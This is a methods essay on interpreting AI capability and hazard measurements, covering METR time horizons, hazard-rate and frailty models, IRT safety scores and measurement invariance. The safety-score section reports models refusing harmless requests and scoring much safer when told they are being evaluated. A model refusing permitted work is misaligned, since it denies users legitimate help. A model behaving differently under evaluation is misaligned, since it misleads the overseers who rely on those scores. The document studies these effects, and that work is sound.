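A time horizon also depends on whose completion times are used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software issues to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If this factor were the same for every task, switching from contractors to maintainers would only change the unit, and all ratios between horizons would stay the same. If the factor varies between tasks, the switch can change those ratios.

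For example, suppose two agents have horizons of 20 and 100 minutes in contractor time, a ratio of 5. If contractors are 5 times slower than maintainers on tasks of about 20 minutes and 18 times slower on tasks of about 100 minutes, the horizons in maintainer time are 4 and 5.6 minutes, a ratio of 1.4. If the two factors are swapped, the ratio is 18. METR tested too few issues to show which pattern holds in general, but in its tests the agents' success rates fit contractor time better than maintainer time.

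This could also affect doubling times. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming issues, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. They suggest that the benchmark's annotators, who estimated times for engineers who knew the code, may have underestimated contractor time more for easy tasks than for hard ones. If annotated time rose roughly with the square of contractor time, each doubling in contractor time would count as two doublings in annotated time, which alone would explain the difference. The tasks also differ in other ways, so this explanation is a guess.

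Error from the sample of tasks affects ratios of time horizons less than single horizons. Tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so a sample that happens to contain easier ones raises every agent's horizon. Much of this error cancels when we divide one horizon by another, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

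### Equal gaps in capability, equal ratios of horizons

The ECI and time horizons seem to give different pictures of progress, since frontier models rise on one along a fairly straight line and on the other along an exponential curve. The formula that Ho and colleagues fitted to convert capability into horizons connects the two:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

If one model's capability exceeds another's by g, dividing their horizons gives exp(3.69 × g). The constant 4.58 cancels, and so does the starting level. Equal gaps in capability therefore become equal ratios of horizons, as equal gaps in Elo rating become equal ratios of odds. Three models from the paper happen to be equally spaced:

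| Model | Capability | Gap from the row above | Predicted horizon | Ratio to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | | 8.2 minutes | |
| o1-mini (high) | 2.16 | 0.35 | 30 minutes | 3.6 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 0.35 | 108 minutes | 3.6 |

The second step is 3.6 times as large as the first in minutes but the same size in capability units. The straight line and the exponential curve show the same trend on two scales, so neither chart can show whether AI progress is "really" linear or exponential.

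Mapping capability to time horizon gives a ratio claim that the ECI can't support by itself. GPT-5's capability is 1.05 above GPT-4's, which implies a horizon about 48 times as long. This ratio stays the same if we change the zero or unit of capability and adjust the formula to match. But it is a prediction about human minutes, and it is subject to the error of the fit. Ho and colleagues report an R² of 0.85 for the logarithm of the horizon, after fitting the formula to about 60% of the shared models and keeping the rest for validation. The log-odds of a model's score on one science benchmark, GPQA Diamond, predicted horizons less well, with an R² of 0.75.

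Exponentiating also magnifies errors. An error of 0.1 in capability changes the predicted horizon by a factor of 1.45. Ho and colleagues estimate that frontier capability grew by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. When they extended the trend by three years, to October 2028, the interval for the predicted horizon ran from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

### Whether twice the horizon is twice the capability

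METR's 2026 estimates of the 50% time horizon are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, Opus 4.6 would be about 2.5 times as capable as Opus 4.5, and that one upgrade would have added more capability (426 minutes) than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes).

Critics of the literal reading find this absurd. Weakening "proportional" to "linear" doesn't avoid the objection, because the ratio of the two gaps stays the same. The step from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 was also larger than the step from zero to Opus 4.1.

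The critics propose instead that the exponential lies in how long tasks take people. Suppose a person's time on a task grows as exp(b − a), where b is the task's difficulty and a is the person's ability. A task that takes twice as long is then only 0.69 units harder, and each doubling of the horizon is an equal step in difficulty. Psychometric models of response times often have this form, with differences in ability multiplying the time taken. The raw results on METR's tasks also fit this view, since each additional 6 percentage points of tasks solved goes with roughly one doubling of the horizon. A model that solves 70% of the tasks has about ten times the horizon of one that solves 50%, but few people would call a programmer who solved 70% ten times as good as one who solved 50%.

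The best reply is that employers pay for hours of work, and a system that can take over a 12-hour task replaces more paid labour than one that can take over a 5-hour task. On this view, our sense that the upgrade was modest may be unreliable, much as we underestimate large increases in brightness and loudness because we perceive them on a roughly logarithmic scale. If "capability" means the amount of human labour in the longest task a system can handle, then a ratio of horizons is a ratio of capabilities.

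That definition is coherent, but it also commits its user to a success level. At 80%, the horizon of Opus 4.6 is only about 1.4 times that of Opus 4.5, so an employer who needs 80% reliability gets a much smaller multiple than one who can use a system that fails half the time. Even the right horizon doesn't measure economic value directly. As horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, the measured effect of AI on software developers in METR's own studies went from a slowdown of about 20% to a speed-up of about 20%, with many caveats. The value of a longer horizon depends on how many tasks of the new lengths an employer has, how much failures cost, and how closely the work resembles METR's tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those without clear feedback.

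### What METR can measure now

Recent models are close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A lower bound can support a claim such as "at least 1.3 times the horizon of Opus 4.6", but not an exact ratio. Horizons at high success rates are also hard to measure, and Kwa and colleagues could not confidently estimate 95% horizons from their tasks.

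Estimates below the limit can still change with the analysis. METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes in January 2026, before a March correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. If a correction lowers one model's horizon by 20% and doesn't change another's, the ratio of the first to the second also falls by 20%.

A model's estimated time horizon can also fall when the model succeeds on more tasks. If we edit the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed, its estimated 50% horizon falls by about 25%, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper and it drops to 50% at a shorter task length. A single logistic curve probably doesn't suit both the very short tasks and the longer ones. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at about one minute, where one set of tasks ends and another begins. When two horizons are close, it is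 safer to compare the models' success rates on tasks of about that length.

### Difficulty in bits

Hernández-Orallo's C-test avoids human timings. It asks AI models to continue sequences, and it defines a sequence's difficulty by the amount of information that another language model, the reference machine, needs in order to continue it. An item's difficulty is the smallest value, over all hints that work, of

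bits in the hint + log₂(tokens that the reference machine generates)

Less predictable hints take more bits. For example, a word to which the reference machine assigns a probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits. The search for hints can't be exhaustive, so each published difficulty is an upper bound.

One item cycles through Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week. The 13 terms shown include only four of the five tastes. The reference machine, a small open model called Qwen3-14B, failed without a hint and with the hint "basic tastes". It succeeded with the hint "5 basic tastes", generating 1,184 tokens. The hint adds 31.6 bits and the tokens add 10.2, so the item's difficulty is 41.8 bits. A model's ability is the difficulty at which a logistic curve fitted to its results falls to 50%.

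Hernández-Orallo gave the test to 12 models. Difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with accuracy over the 51 items that passed all the checks with Qwen3-14B. Ability had a rank correlation of +0.76 with the ECI over the 10 models that also appear there. These results support the test's ordering of items and models, but they can't support the claim that its scale is a ratio scale, because rank correlations stay the same under any increasing transformation.

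That claim depends on where the scale's zero is. An item has zero bits of hint if the reference machine can continue it unaided, so using a different machine might move the zero. The theory behind the test relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a sequence, which is the same for all universal machines only up to an additive constant that can be large. If changing machines added 100 bits to abilities of 50 and 100 bits, they would become 150 and 200, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.33.

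Hernández-Orallo tested this by calculating abilities with three reference machines and fitting a straight line to each pair of results. The intercepts were +7, +1 and −3 bits, and all three 95% intervals included zero. Abilities under Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times those under Qwen3-14B, as if measured in a smaller unit. The next table gives abilities for two of the models, each calculated as the midpoint between the difficulties at which the model's fitted curve crosses two thirds and one third.

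| Reference machine | Claude Haiku 4.5 (bits) | GPT-5.6 Sol (bits) | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 160 | 73 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 121 | 239 | 118 | 2.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 78 | 152 | 74 | 1.9 |

The ratio stays within about 8% while the gap varies by more than 60%, the opposite of what a shifting zero would produce. This is better evidence for a ratio scale than most ability scores have, but it is still limited. The three machines are similar, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and two belong to the same family. Two very weak examinees have abilities near zero under every machine, which helps keep the lines close to the origin. Without them, the intercepts are still compatible with zero but have wider intervals. The hardest item under Qwen3-8B has only 190 bits, so the 239 in the table is an extrapolation.

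The zero is an extrapolation in another respect, because even the easiest items require 7 or 8 bits, all from the tokens. The data used to fit each curve include artificial successes at zero bits, two for every item. Removing them changed no ability estimate by more than 6 bits under Qwen3-14B, so they probably didn't create the result.

Item difficulties change much more from one machine to another than abilities do. One sequence has a difficulty of 12 bits under Qwen3-14B and 103 under Phi-4-reasoning, while another has 66 under Qwen3-14B and 8 under Phi-4-reasoning. A claim that one item is twice as difficult as another therefore holds only for a named machine, even if ratios of ability, which average over many items, stay roughly the same across machines.

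Even if the zero point is valid, a ratio claim depends on whether we count bits or search steps. A systematic search that tries more probable hints first needs up to about 2^d steps to solve an item of d bits, so adding one bit doubles the search and doubling the bits squares it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 87 bits and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 160, so we could call Sol 1.8 times as capable if we count bits, or about 10^22 times as capable if we count steps. Ratios between METR's time horizons likewise depend on whether we use minutes or their logarithm.

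### Scales anchored to people and tasks

ADeLe, a framework that Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in 2025, rates each test question on 18 kinds of demand, such as quantitative reasoning, from level 0 to level 5 and above. A language model assigns the levels using written rubrics. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, these are ratio scales with an absolute zero, on which doubling the demand halves the log-odds of success.

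Taken literally, that rule can't describe hard questions. If the log-odds are 2 at level 1, they are 1 at level 2 and 0.5 at level 4, giving success rates of 88%, 73% and 62%. Halving a positive number never makes it negative, so the success rate would never fall below 50%, however demanding the question. The claim that level 4 is twice level 2 therefore needs a different justification, although level 0 may well mark the absence of a demand.

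The same paper offers one by tying the levels to the share p of the world's population that would succeed:

L = −log_B(p)

Level 0 now means that everyone succeeds, so the zero point isn't a convention once we have chosen the population. With a base B of 10, a question that one person in 100 can answer is at level 2, and a question that one in 10,000 can answer is at level 4. With a base of 2, the levels are 6.6 and 13.3, so the ratio is still 2. In either base, "twice the level" means that the success rate is squared.

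A different population can change the ratio, though. If university graduates are ten times as likely to answer each question correctly, with success rates of 10% and 0.1%, the levels among graduates are 1 and 3, and the ratio is 3. The whole world is a sensible reference population, but nobody has tested a representative sample of it. The paper uses a language model to extrapolate to everyone from the people who took tests such as PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds' school skills. The top of the scale is especially hard to check. At level 5 in base 10, only one person in 100,000 would succeed, so a sample of 10,000 people would probably include nobody who could.

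Choi's scales take their zero from a domain of tasks instead. In the version that Choi classifies as a ratio scale, which has no upper anchor, the chance of success is

P = [σ(α(θ − β)) − σ(−αβ)] / σ(αβ)

Here α and β are roughly discrimination and difficulty, and P is exactly 0 when θ is 0. With α = 2 and β = 1, success rates at abilities of 0, 1 and 2 are 0%, 43% and 86%. Multiplying θ and β by a constant and dividing α by it leaves these rates unchanged. But adding 1 to θ and β raises the success rate of the person who started at ability 0 from 0% to 10%. So the only admissible rescaling within this family of curves is multiplication by a constant.

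Choi's zero supports ratios only for readers who accept the restriction to one family of curves. If the curves could be redrawn, squaring every θ would keep both the zero and the predictions but change the ratios. The zero is also hard to locate in practice. Choi concedes that the usual estimation method fixes the scale by assuming a distribution of abilities, so the zero depends on the people in the calibration sample. So far, Choi uses this version only to describe how learners' performance grows over time, not to measure ability.

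## Judging claims about hazard scores

In AI evaluation, "hazard" has two meanings. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, a hazard rate is the rate at which something fails, given that it hasn't failed yet. For an AI agent, it is the rate of failure per unit of task length. In AI safety, a hazard score usually describes how dangerous a model is. The two can move in opposite directions. If an agent becomes more reliable at breaking into computer systems, its hazard rate on those tasks falls, but it becomes more dangerous.

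The claim that one agent has "half the hazard" of another can be about failure rates or danger. Both appear to have a natural zero (no failures, or no harm), which a ratio claim requires. The claim is legitimate for failure rates if the agents' hazards have the same shape. For danger, its legitimacy depends on what the speaker is counting.

### A constant failure rate and its half-life

The simplest assumption is that an agent's failure rate never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to METR's results. If an agent fails at a constant rate λ (lambda) per minute of task length, its chance of completing a task of length t is

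S(t) = exp(−λt)

As with METR's time horizons, t is human working time. The half-life T is the length at which success falls to one half. Setting exp(−λT) equal to 1/2 and taking logarithms gives

T = ln 2 / λ

An agent with a failure rate of 0.01 per minute has a half-life, or 50% time horizon, of 69 minutes. It completes 50% of 69-minute tasks and 25% of tasks twice as long, because doubling the length squares the chance of success.

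The model also predicts the other horizons. Success falls to p at a length of −ln(p)/λ, so when we divide the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon, λ cancels:

ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

Every agent's 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon about a seventh, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord compared the first prediction with METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error.

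A constant hazard rate would arise if a long task were a chain of subtasks and failing any of them failed the whole task. This would explain why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of completing each day's work, it completes both days' work only 25% of the time.

Under this model, "B has half the hazard of A" is meaningful because changing the unit of time doesn't affect the ratio. B's horizon is then twice A's at every success level, and B's chance of success on any task is the square root of A's. Where A succeeds 64% of the time, B succeeds 80% of the time. Halving the hazard roughly halves the failure rate on short tasks, where B fails about 1% of the time if A fails 2%, but reduces it by a smaller proportion on longer tasks. On a task that A fails 75% of the time, B fails 50% of the time. Hazard is measured per minute of human time, so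 the ratio also depends on whose completion times METR uses, just as ratios of horizons do.

### When the rate changes with task length

Ord judged that constant-hazard curves fitted METR's data about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one parameter fewer, but didn't test this formally. Constant-hazard curves fitted the human results less well. People completed about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate at that length was above 20%.

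The Weibull model, the usual next step in survival analysis, lets the rate change:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the scale of task lengths and k sets the shape of the hazard. The hazard rate at length t is (k/s)(t/s)^(k−1). It is constant if k = 1, falls with length if k < 1, and rises with length if k > 1.

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull model and found k significantly below 1 for every AI model. The best ones had values between 0.6 and 0.9, while the value for people was about 0.37. The better fit alone proved little, since the Weibull model has an extra parameter, but the k values changed Ord's mind. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate and that their rates decline systematically.

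In the Weibull model, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.322^(1/k), or 0.15 when k is 0.6. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of k between about 0.63 and 0.82.

If two agents have the same k, the ratio of their hazards is the same at every task length, so "half the hazard" is still meaningful. But halving the hazard at every length no longer doubles the horizons. With k = 0.6, it multiplies every horizon by 2^(1/0.6), or about 3.2.

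If k differs, the ratio depends on the task length. In the table, agents X and Y both have a 50% horizon of 100 minutes, but X has k = 1 and Y has k = 0.5.

| Task length (minutes) | Success of X | Success of Y | Hazard of Y ÷ hazard of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 93% | 5 |
| 25 | 84% | 71% | 1 |
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| 400 | 6% | 25% | 0.25 |

The claim "Y has half the hazard of X" is true only at a task length of 100 minutes. A comparison of hazards with different shapes has to specify the task length.

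Claims about very short tasks also depend on which curve is fitted. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted seven language models better and METR's logistic curve fitted seven others better. The two curves agree in the middle but diverge at the ends. According to Ord, the Weibull model's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the one METR's curve implies. Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

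### Tasks that differ in difficulty

A declining hazard could also come from the mix of tasks. In a footnote to the 2025 paper, Ord pointed out that some tasks may be easier per minute than others, and that averaging over them would make the overall hazard appear to decline.

Suppose that at every length, half the tasks have a constant failure rate of 0.01 per minute and half have 0.1. The average success rate is 64% on 10-minute tasks and 28% on 60-minute tasks. The hazard rate calculated from this average curve starts at 0.055 per minute and falls to 0.036 at 10 minutes and 0.010 at 60 minutes. It falls even though each task's hazard is constant, because the agent almost never completes the harder tasks once they are long, so nearly all the successes at those lengths come from the easier ones.

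Frailty models separate the two effects by giving each task its own multiplier Z, called its frailty:

p = exp(−Z(t/s)^k)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on one particular task. If two tasks have the same length and the first has twice the Z of the second, the agent's hazard is twice as high on the first.

The data can't fix Z and s separately. If we multiply every Z by a constant c and multiply s by c^(1/k), then

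cZ × (t / (c^(1/k) s))^k = cZ × (t/s)^k / c = Z(t/s)^k

and every prediction stays the same. With k = 2, for example, we can quadruple all the frailties and double s. A single value of Z or s therefore means nothing until someone fixes the scale. The ratio of two tasks' frailties doesn't change under this rescaling, nor does the ratio of two agents' hazards on the same task. If an analyst fits two agents separately, their values of s are comparable only when both fits use the same convention, such as a median Z of 1. Setting the mean to 1 isn't always possible, because in some of these models the mean is infinite.

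A horizon can describe success on a typical task or average success over all tasks, and the two can differ when tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's data with a model that includes this variation. The 80% horizon differed by about a factor of ten depending on which kind of success was used.

### Why one horizon curve fits falling and rising hazards

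In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) used the frailty model and found that a time-horizon curve mostly cannot show how an agent's hazard changes during a task.

METR's curve can be written as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β the slope. We can produce this curve exactly by letting frailties follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The average of exp(−Zu) over that distribution is 1/(1 + u), and setting u = (t/h)^β gives METR's curve with a within-task shape of k = β.

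Zhao proves that for every shape k from β upwards, some distribution of frailty gives the same curve, and that for k below β none does. Mixing tasks of different difficulty can only make the average curve shallower than the curves of the individual tasks. The curve therefore gives a lower limit for k but no upper limit. With a slope of 0.8, hazards within tasks could be falling (k = 0.8), constant (k = 1) or rising (k = 2), and no number of additional tasks with one run each would distinguish these cases.

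The same is true of a Weibull curve. A fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6. In a simulation where tasks varied in difficulty but each had a constant hazard, Zhao's Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53. An analyst could easily have mistaken that for evidence that the hazard declines within tasks.

### What repeated runs add

Running an agent twice on the same task gives new information. If the two runs are independent once we know the task, the chance that both succeed is

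p² = exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) t/s)^k)

The right-hand side is the chance of a single success on a task with the same frailty and 2^(1/k) times the length. Averaging over tasks preserves this relation. If we plot success rate against the base-2 logarithm of task length, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by 1/k. A constant hazard gives a shift of exactly 1, so the agent succeeds twice on 30-minute tasks as often as it succeeds once on 60-minute tasks. The shift is larger if the hazard falls and smaller if it rises.

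The next table shows an agent with a 50% horizon of 100 minutes and a slope of 0.8.

| Hazard within tasks | k | One run succeeds at 100 minutes | Two runs both succeed at 100 minutes | Length at which one run succeeds equally rarely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% | 238 minutes |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% | 200 minutes |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% | 141 minutes |

When repeated runs usually agree, as in the last row, tasks of the same length must differ widely in how hard they are for the agent. Those differences flatten the average curve, so success on each task must fall more steeply with length than the average does. If it falls steeply enough, the hazard within the task is rising.

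Part of this holds without assuming the Weibull form. If the average hazard up to each point never increases with length, the shift is at least 1 everywhere. A shift below 1 is therefore evidence against a constant or declining average hazard.

### The findings on METR's data

METR's data include such repeated runs. According to Zhao, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that when an agent repeated a task, all its runs agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% that would be expected if runs were independent. Zhao estimated 1/k from this agreement in two releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks.

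In the main analyses, no model had a 95% interval for 1/k entirely above 1. The repeated runs therefore provide no evidence that hazards decline within individual tasks, but they don't rule out a decline.

For the strongest models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, the estimates point the other way. In the older release, all five had intervals entirely below 1, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54. At 0.30, GPT-5 is as likely to succeed twice on one-hour tasks as once on a 74-minute task. If the hazard were constant, the longer task would be 120 minutes.

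The results from the newer release are less clear. Nine of ten strong models had intervals below 1 when Zhao used all pairs of runs, and three of five did when the runs had to come from different batches. But when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten had an interval below 1. The difference might come from the mix of tasks or from errors in the human times, but Zhao couldn't identify the cause.

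These results rest on several assumptions that the data can't verify:

- Runs of a task are independent once we know the task. If runs launched together share a server fault, they agree more often, and a constant hazard then looks like a rising one. Comparing runs from different batches removes this problem only when the fault affects a single batch. Correlation would have to be substantial to explain the results on its own, between 0.57 and 0.77 for the strong models in the older release.
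- The distribution of difficulty doesn't change with task length, and METR's decisions about which tasks to rerun don't distort it.
- METR's logistic form is right for the average curve.
- A task that takes a person t minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer one. Without this assumption, k describes how difficulty varies between tasks of different lengths and says nothing about what happens during a task.

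Use of the word "hazard" depends most on the last assumption. METR never observes the same task at two lengths, so a k above 1 could mean that errors compound as an agent works, or that tasks become harder for AI faster than they become longer for people.

Nguyen and Fithian's results give a reason to take the second reading seriously. They fitted a flexible curve relating a task's difficulty for AI to the time humans take, using data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A hazard rate calculated from these data would be low between 2 and 30 minutes for every agent, because of the tasks METR happened to include.

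Ord's revised view still holds as a description of the average curve. That curve is enough to predict success on a new task of known length from the same mix of tasks. But it doesn't follow that an agent that has worked without error for an hour has become less likely to fail in the next minute.

### Watching errors within a task

Researchers can observe this directly in controlled experiments. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary that maps common words to whole numbers. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model tested this way, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its sequences.

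Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. A hazard rate is the chance of failure given no failure so far, so this result shows that the hazard rose. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors. This second effect occurs after a first mistake, so it matters for tasks in which an agent can make an error and recover. The effect of earlier errors disappeared in models that reason at length before answering.

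Even within one task, a single hazard rate can combine errors that change differently as the task gets longer. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tracked three kinds of error separately. Errors in recognising duplicate records rose with task length, errors in processing the current input stayed roughly stable, and the models made no errors in keeping a counter. Whether the overall hazard rate rises can therefore depend on how much of the task requires remembering information from much earlier.

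### What latent safety scores can rank

A latent safety score is meant to measure danger in the second sense of "hazard". Analysts estimate it like an ability score, but the items are requests that test how a model behaves. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* covers 192 models and 5,255 items from eight benchmarks. A response counts as a success if the benchmark rewards it, which on most of the benchmarks means refusing a harmful request. On OR-Bench-Hard, it means answering a harmless request that looks harmful, and on TruthfulQA, it means answering truthfully.

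The researchers fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave each AI model up to eight scores. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 AI models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the scores, two explained 69%, and three 77%.

| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard at the opposite end |
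| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC |

The number of factors is uncertain because some criteria favoured two, but one was clearly too few. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) and moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

These scores can rank models on one benchmark or one factor. A fixed test of 25 items per factor put new models in nearly the same order as the full set did, with rank correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. But a high rank isn't always good, since a model that refuses everything would come first in refusal strictness. Models that scored well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77, because they also refused harmless requests.

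Ranking models by overall danger requires deciding how to weight the scores. Scores on AHB and TruthfulQA had a correlation of −0.56, so a model that looks safer on one tends to look less safe on the other. A plain average also counts refusal several times, and OR-Bench-Hard offsets part of that.

The scores also don't support the claim that one model is "twice as safe" as another. The scale is set by assuming a population mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a score of zero doesn't indicate an absence of danger.

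A safety score also depends on the instructions given to the model. The researchers added a system prompt that told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. With this prompt on every item, the median HarmBench score rose by 1.69, more than one and a half of the assumed standard deviations, although the models were unchanged. The paper also warns that its factor names only summarise patterns in the data, and that reproducing a benchmark's results with fewer items doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. A common scale also doesn't guarantee that items work the same way for every developer's models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines whether they do on HarmBench.

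### Equal ratios of harm, unequal gaps in log-odds

Rates of harmful responses are easier to interpret than latent scores, because a rate of zero means that no harmful responses occurred. But a ratio of rates is a different comparison from a gap on a latent scale. If one model's harmful-response rate rises from 1% to 2% after an update and another's rises from 30% to 60%, both rates double, but the two changes can differ in size on a latent scale.

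| Measure | From 1% to 2% | From 30% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of harmful-response rates | 2 | 2 |
| Difference in percentage points | 1 | 30 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.70 | 1.25 |
| Ratio of safe-response rates | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Ratio of the chances of at least one harmful response in ten independent requests | 1.9 | 1.03 |

The first update raised the rate of harmful responses from 1% to 2% and the second raised it from 30% to 60%, so "twice as many harmful responses" is true of both. On a logistic latent scale, however, the second change is almost 1.8 times as large as the first. The log-odds rose by ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99) = 0.70 in the first update and by ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.30/0.70) = 1.25 in the second. An increase of 0.70 doubles a rate of 1% but raises a rate of 30% only to 46%, so the same gap between latent scores can correspond to different ratios of harmful response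 rates.

The fourth row shows that "twice as harmful" and "half as safe" are different claims. Safe responses fell by about 1% for the first model and by 43% for the second. The last row covers a persistent attacker who makes ten attempts. Doubling the harmful response rate nearly doubles the attacker's chance of success against the first model, but makes little difference against the second, where the attacker nearly always succeeds at either rate.

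### What "twice as hazardous" has to specify

We can say that one model is twice as hazardous as another only if we specify an event, a distribution of situations in which it might occur, and whether we are comparing the probability of the event or the expected harm.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, comes close to meeting these conditions. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, the event is a response that violates the benchmark's assessment standard, and the situations are the benchmark's test prompts. A system's grade depends mostly on how many violations it produces relative to a reference system built from two small open-weight models. "Good" means between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violations, and "Poor" means more than 3 times as many. These ratios are meaningful, but they can change when the reference does. A system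 that violates the standard in 3% of responses would be "Good" against a reference rate of 4% and only "Fair" against 1.5%. The top grade, "Excellent", doesn't depend on the reference system, since MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines it as less than 0.1% violating responses.

The mix of requests can determine which of two models is more hazardous. Suppose model A responds harmfully to 1% of ordinary requests and 40% of adversarial requests, which are designed to get around its safeguards, while model B does so for 2% and 20%. If 1% of requests are adversarial, the overall rates are 1.4% for A and 2.2% for B, so B is about 1.6 times as hazardous. If half are adversarial, the rates are 20.5% and 11%, so A is about 1.9 times as hazardous. Test sets usually contain a far larger share of adversarial requests than ordinary use does, so a ratio measured on a benchmark needn't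 hold in ordinary use.

Expected harm weights the probability of each harmful event by its severity. If model A causes a loss of $100 in 2% of cases and model B causes a loss of $1,000 in 1% of cases, A is twice as hazardous by probability, but B is five times as hazardous by expected loss ($10 per case compared with $2). This calculation requires severity to be measured on a ratio scale, such as dollars lost. Severity grades from 1 to 5 are only ordinal, so which model has the higher expected grade can depend on how the grades are numbered.

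## Testing whether items work the same way for different groups of models

Comparing models' abilities by rank, gap or ratio usually assumes that each item has the same response curve for every model. Truong and Koyejo describe how this assumption could fail on a mathematics benchmark with formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language. If proprietary models handle LaTeX better because of their training data, they may solve more questions than open-source models with the same level of mathematical reasoning. Their ability scores would then overstate their lead in mathematics, and changing the scale's zero or unit would not correct the error.

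### Meredith's definition

The standard definition of measurement invariance comes from the psychometrician Meredith, who published it in 1993. In the version that Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) give in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, a test is invariant for a group g if

F(x | θ, g) = F(x | θ)

for every ability θ and every set of answers x, where F is the cumulative distribution of the answers. In other words, once we know a model's ability, learning its group doesn't change the answers we expect from it.

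An item can be invariant even when groups differ in ability. Suppose an item has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1 for every group. Models with an ability of 1 solve it 73% of the time and models with an ability of 0 solve it 50% of the time, so the stronger group does better even though the item is invariant. Psychometricians call such a real difference "impact". *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) distinguishes impact from differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when a particular item is not invariant. Groups can also have equal success rates on an item with DIF. If the item's difficulty is 1 for the stronger group and 0 for the weaker one, both groups solve it 50% of the time.

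DIF is uniform if the item gives one group the same advantage in log-odds at every ability, as when only the item's difficulty differs between groups. If its discrimination differs, the advantage changes with ability and the DIF is non-uniform. The item may then favour one group among weak models and the other among strong ones. But Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, point out that this reversal can lie outside the relevant range of abilities. For example, an advantage of 0.5 + 0.1θ, where θ is ability, changes sign only at θ = −5, where there may be no models.

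### Four levels of invariance

For scores on a continuous scale, such as benchmark averages, psychometricians usually work with a linear equation:

y = τ + λη + ε

Here y is a model's score on one benchmark and η (eta) is its ability. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected score when ability is zero, the loading λ (lambda) is the number of points each unit of ability adds, and ε is random error. Each level of invariance adds a requirement to the level before.

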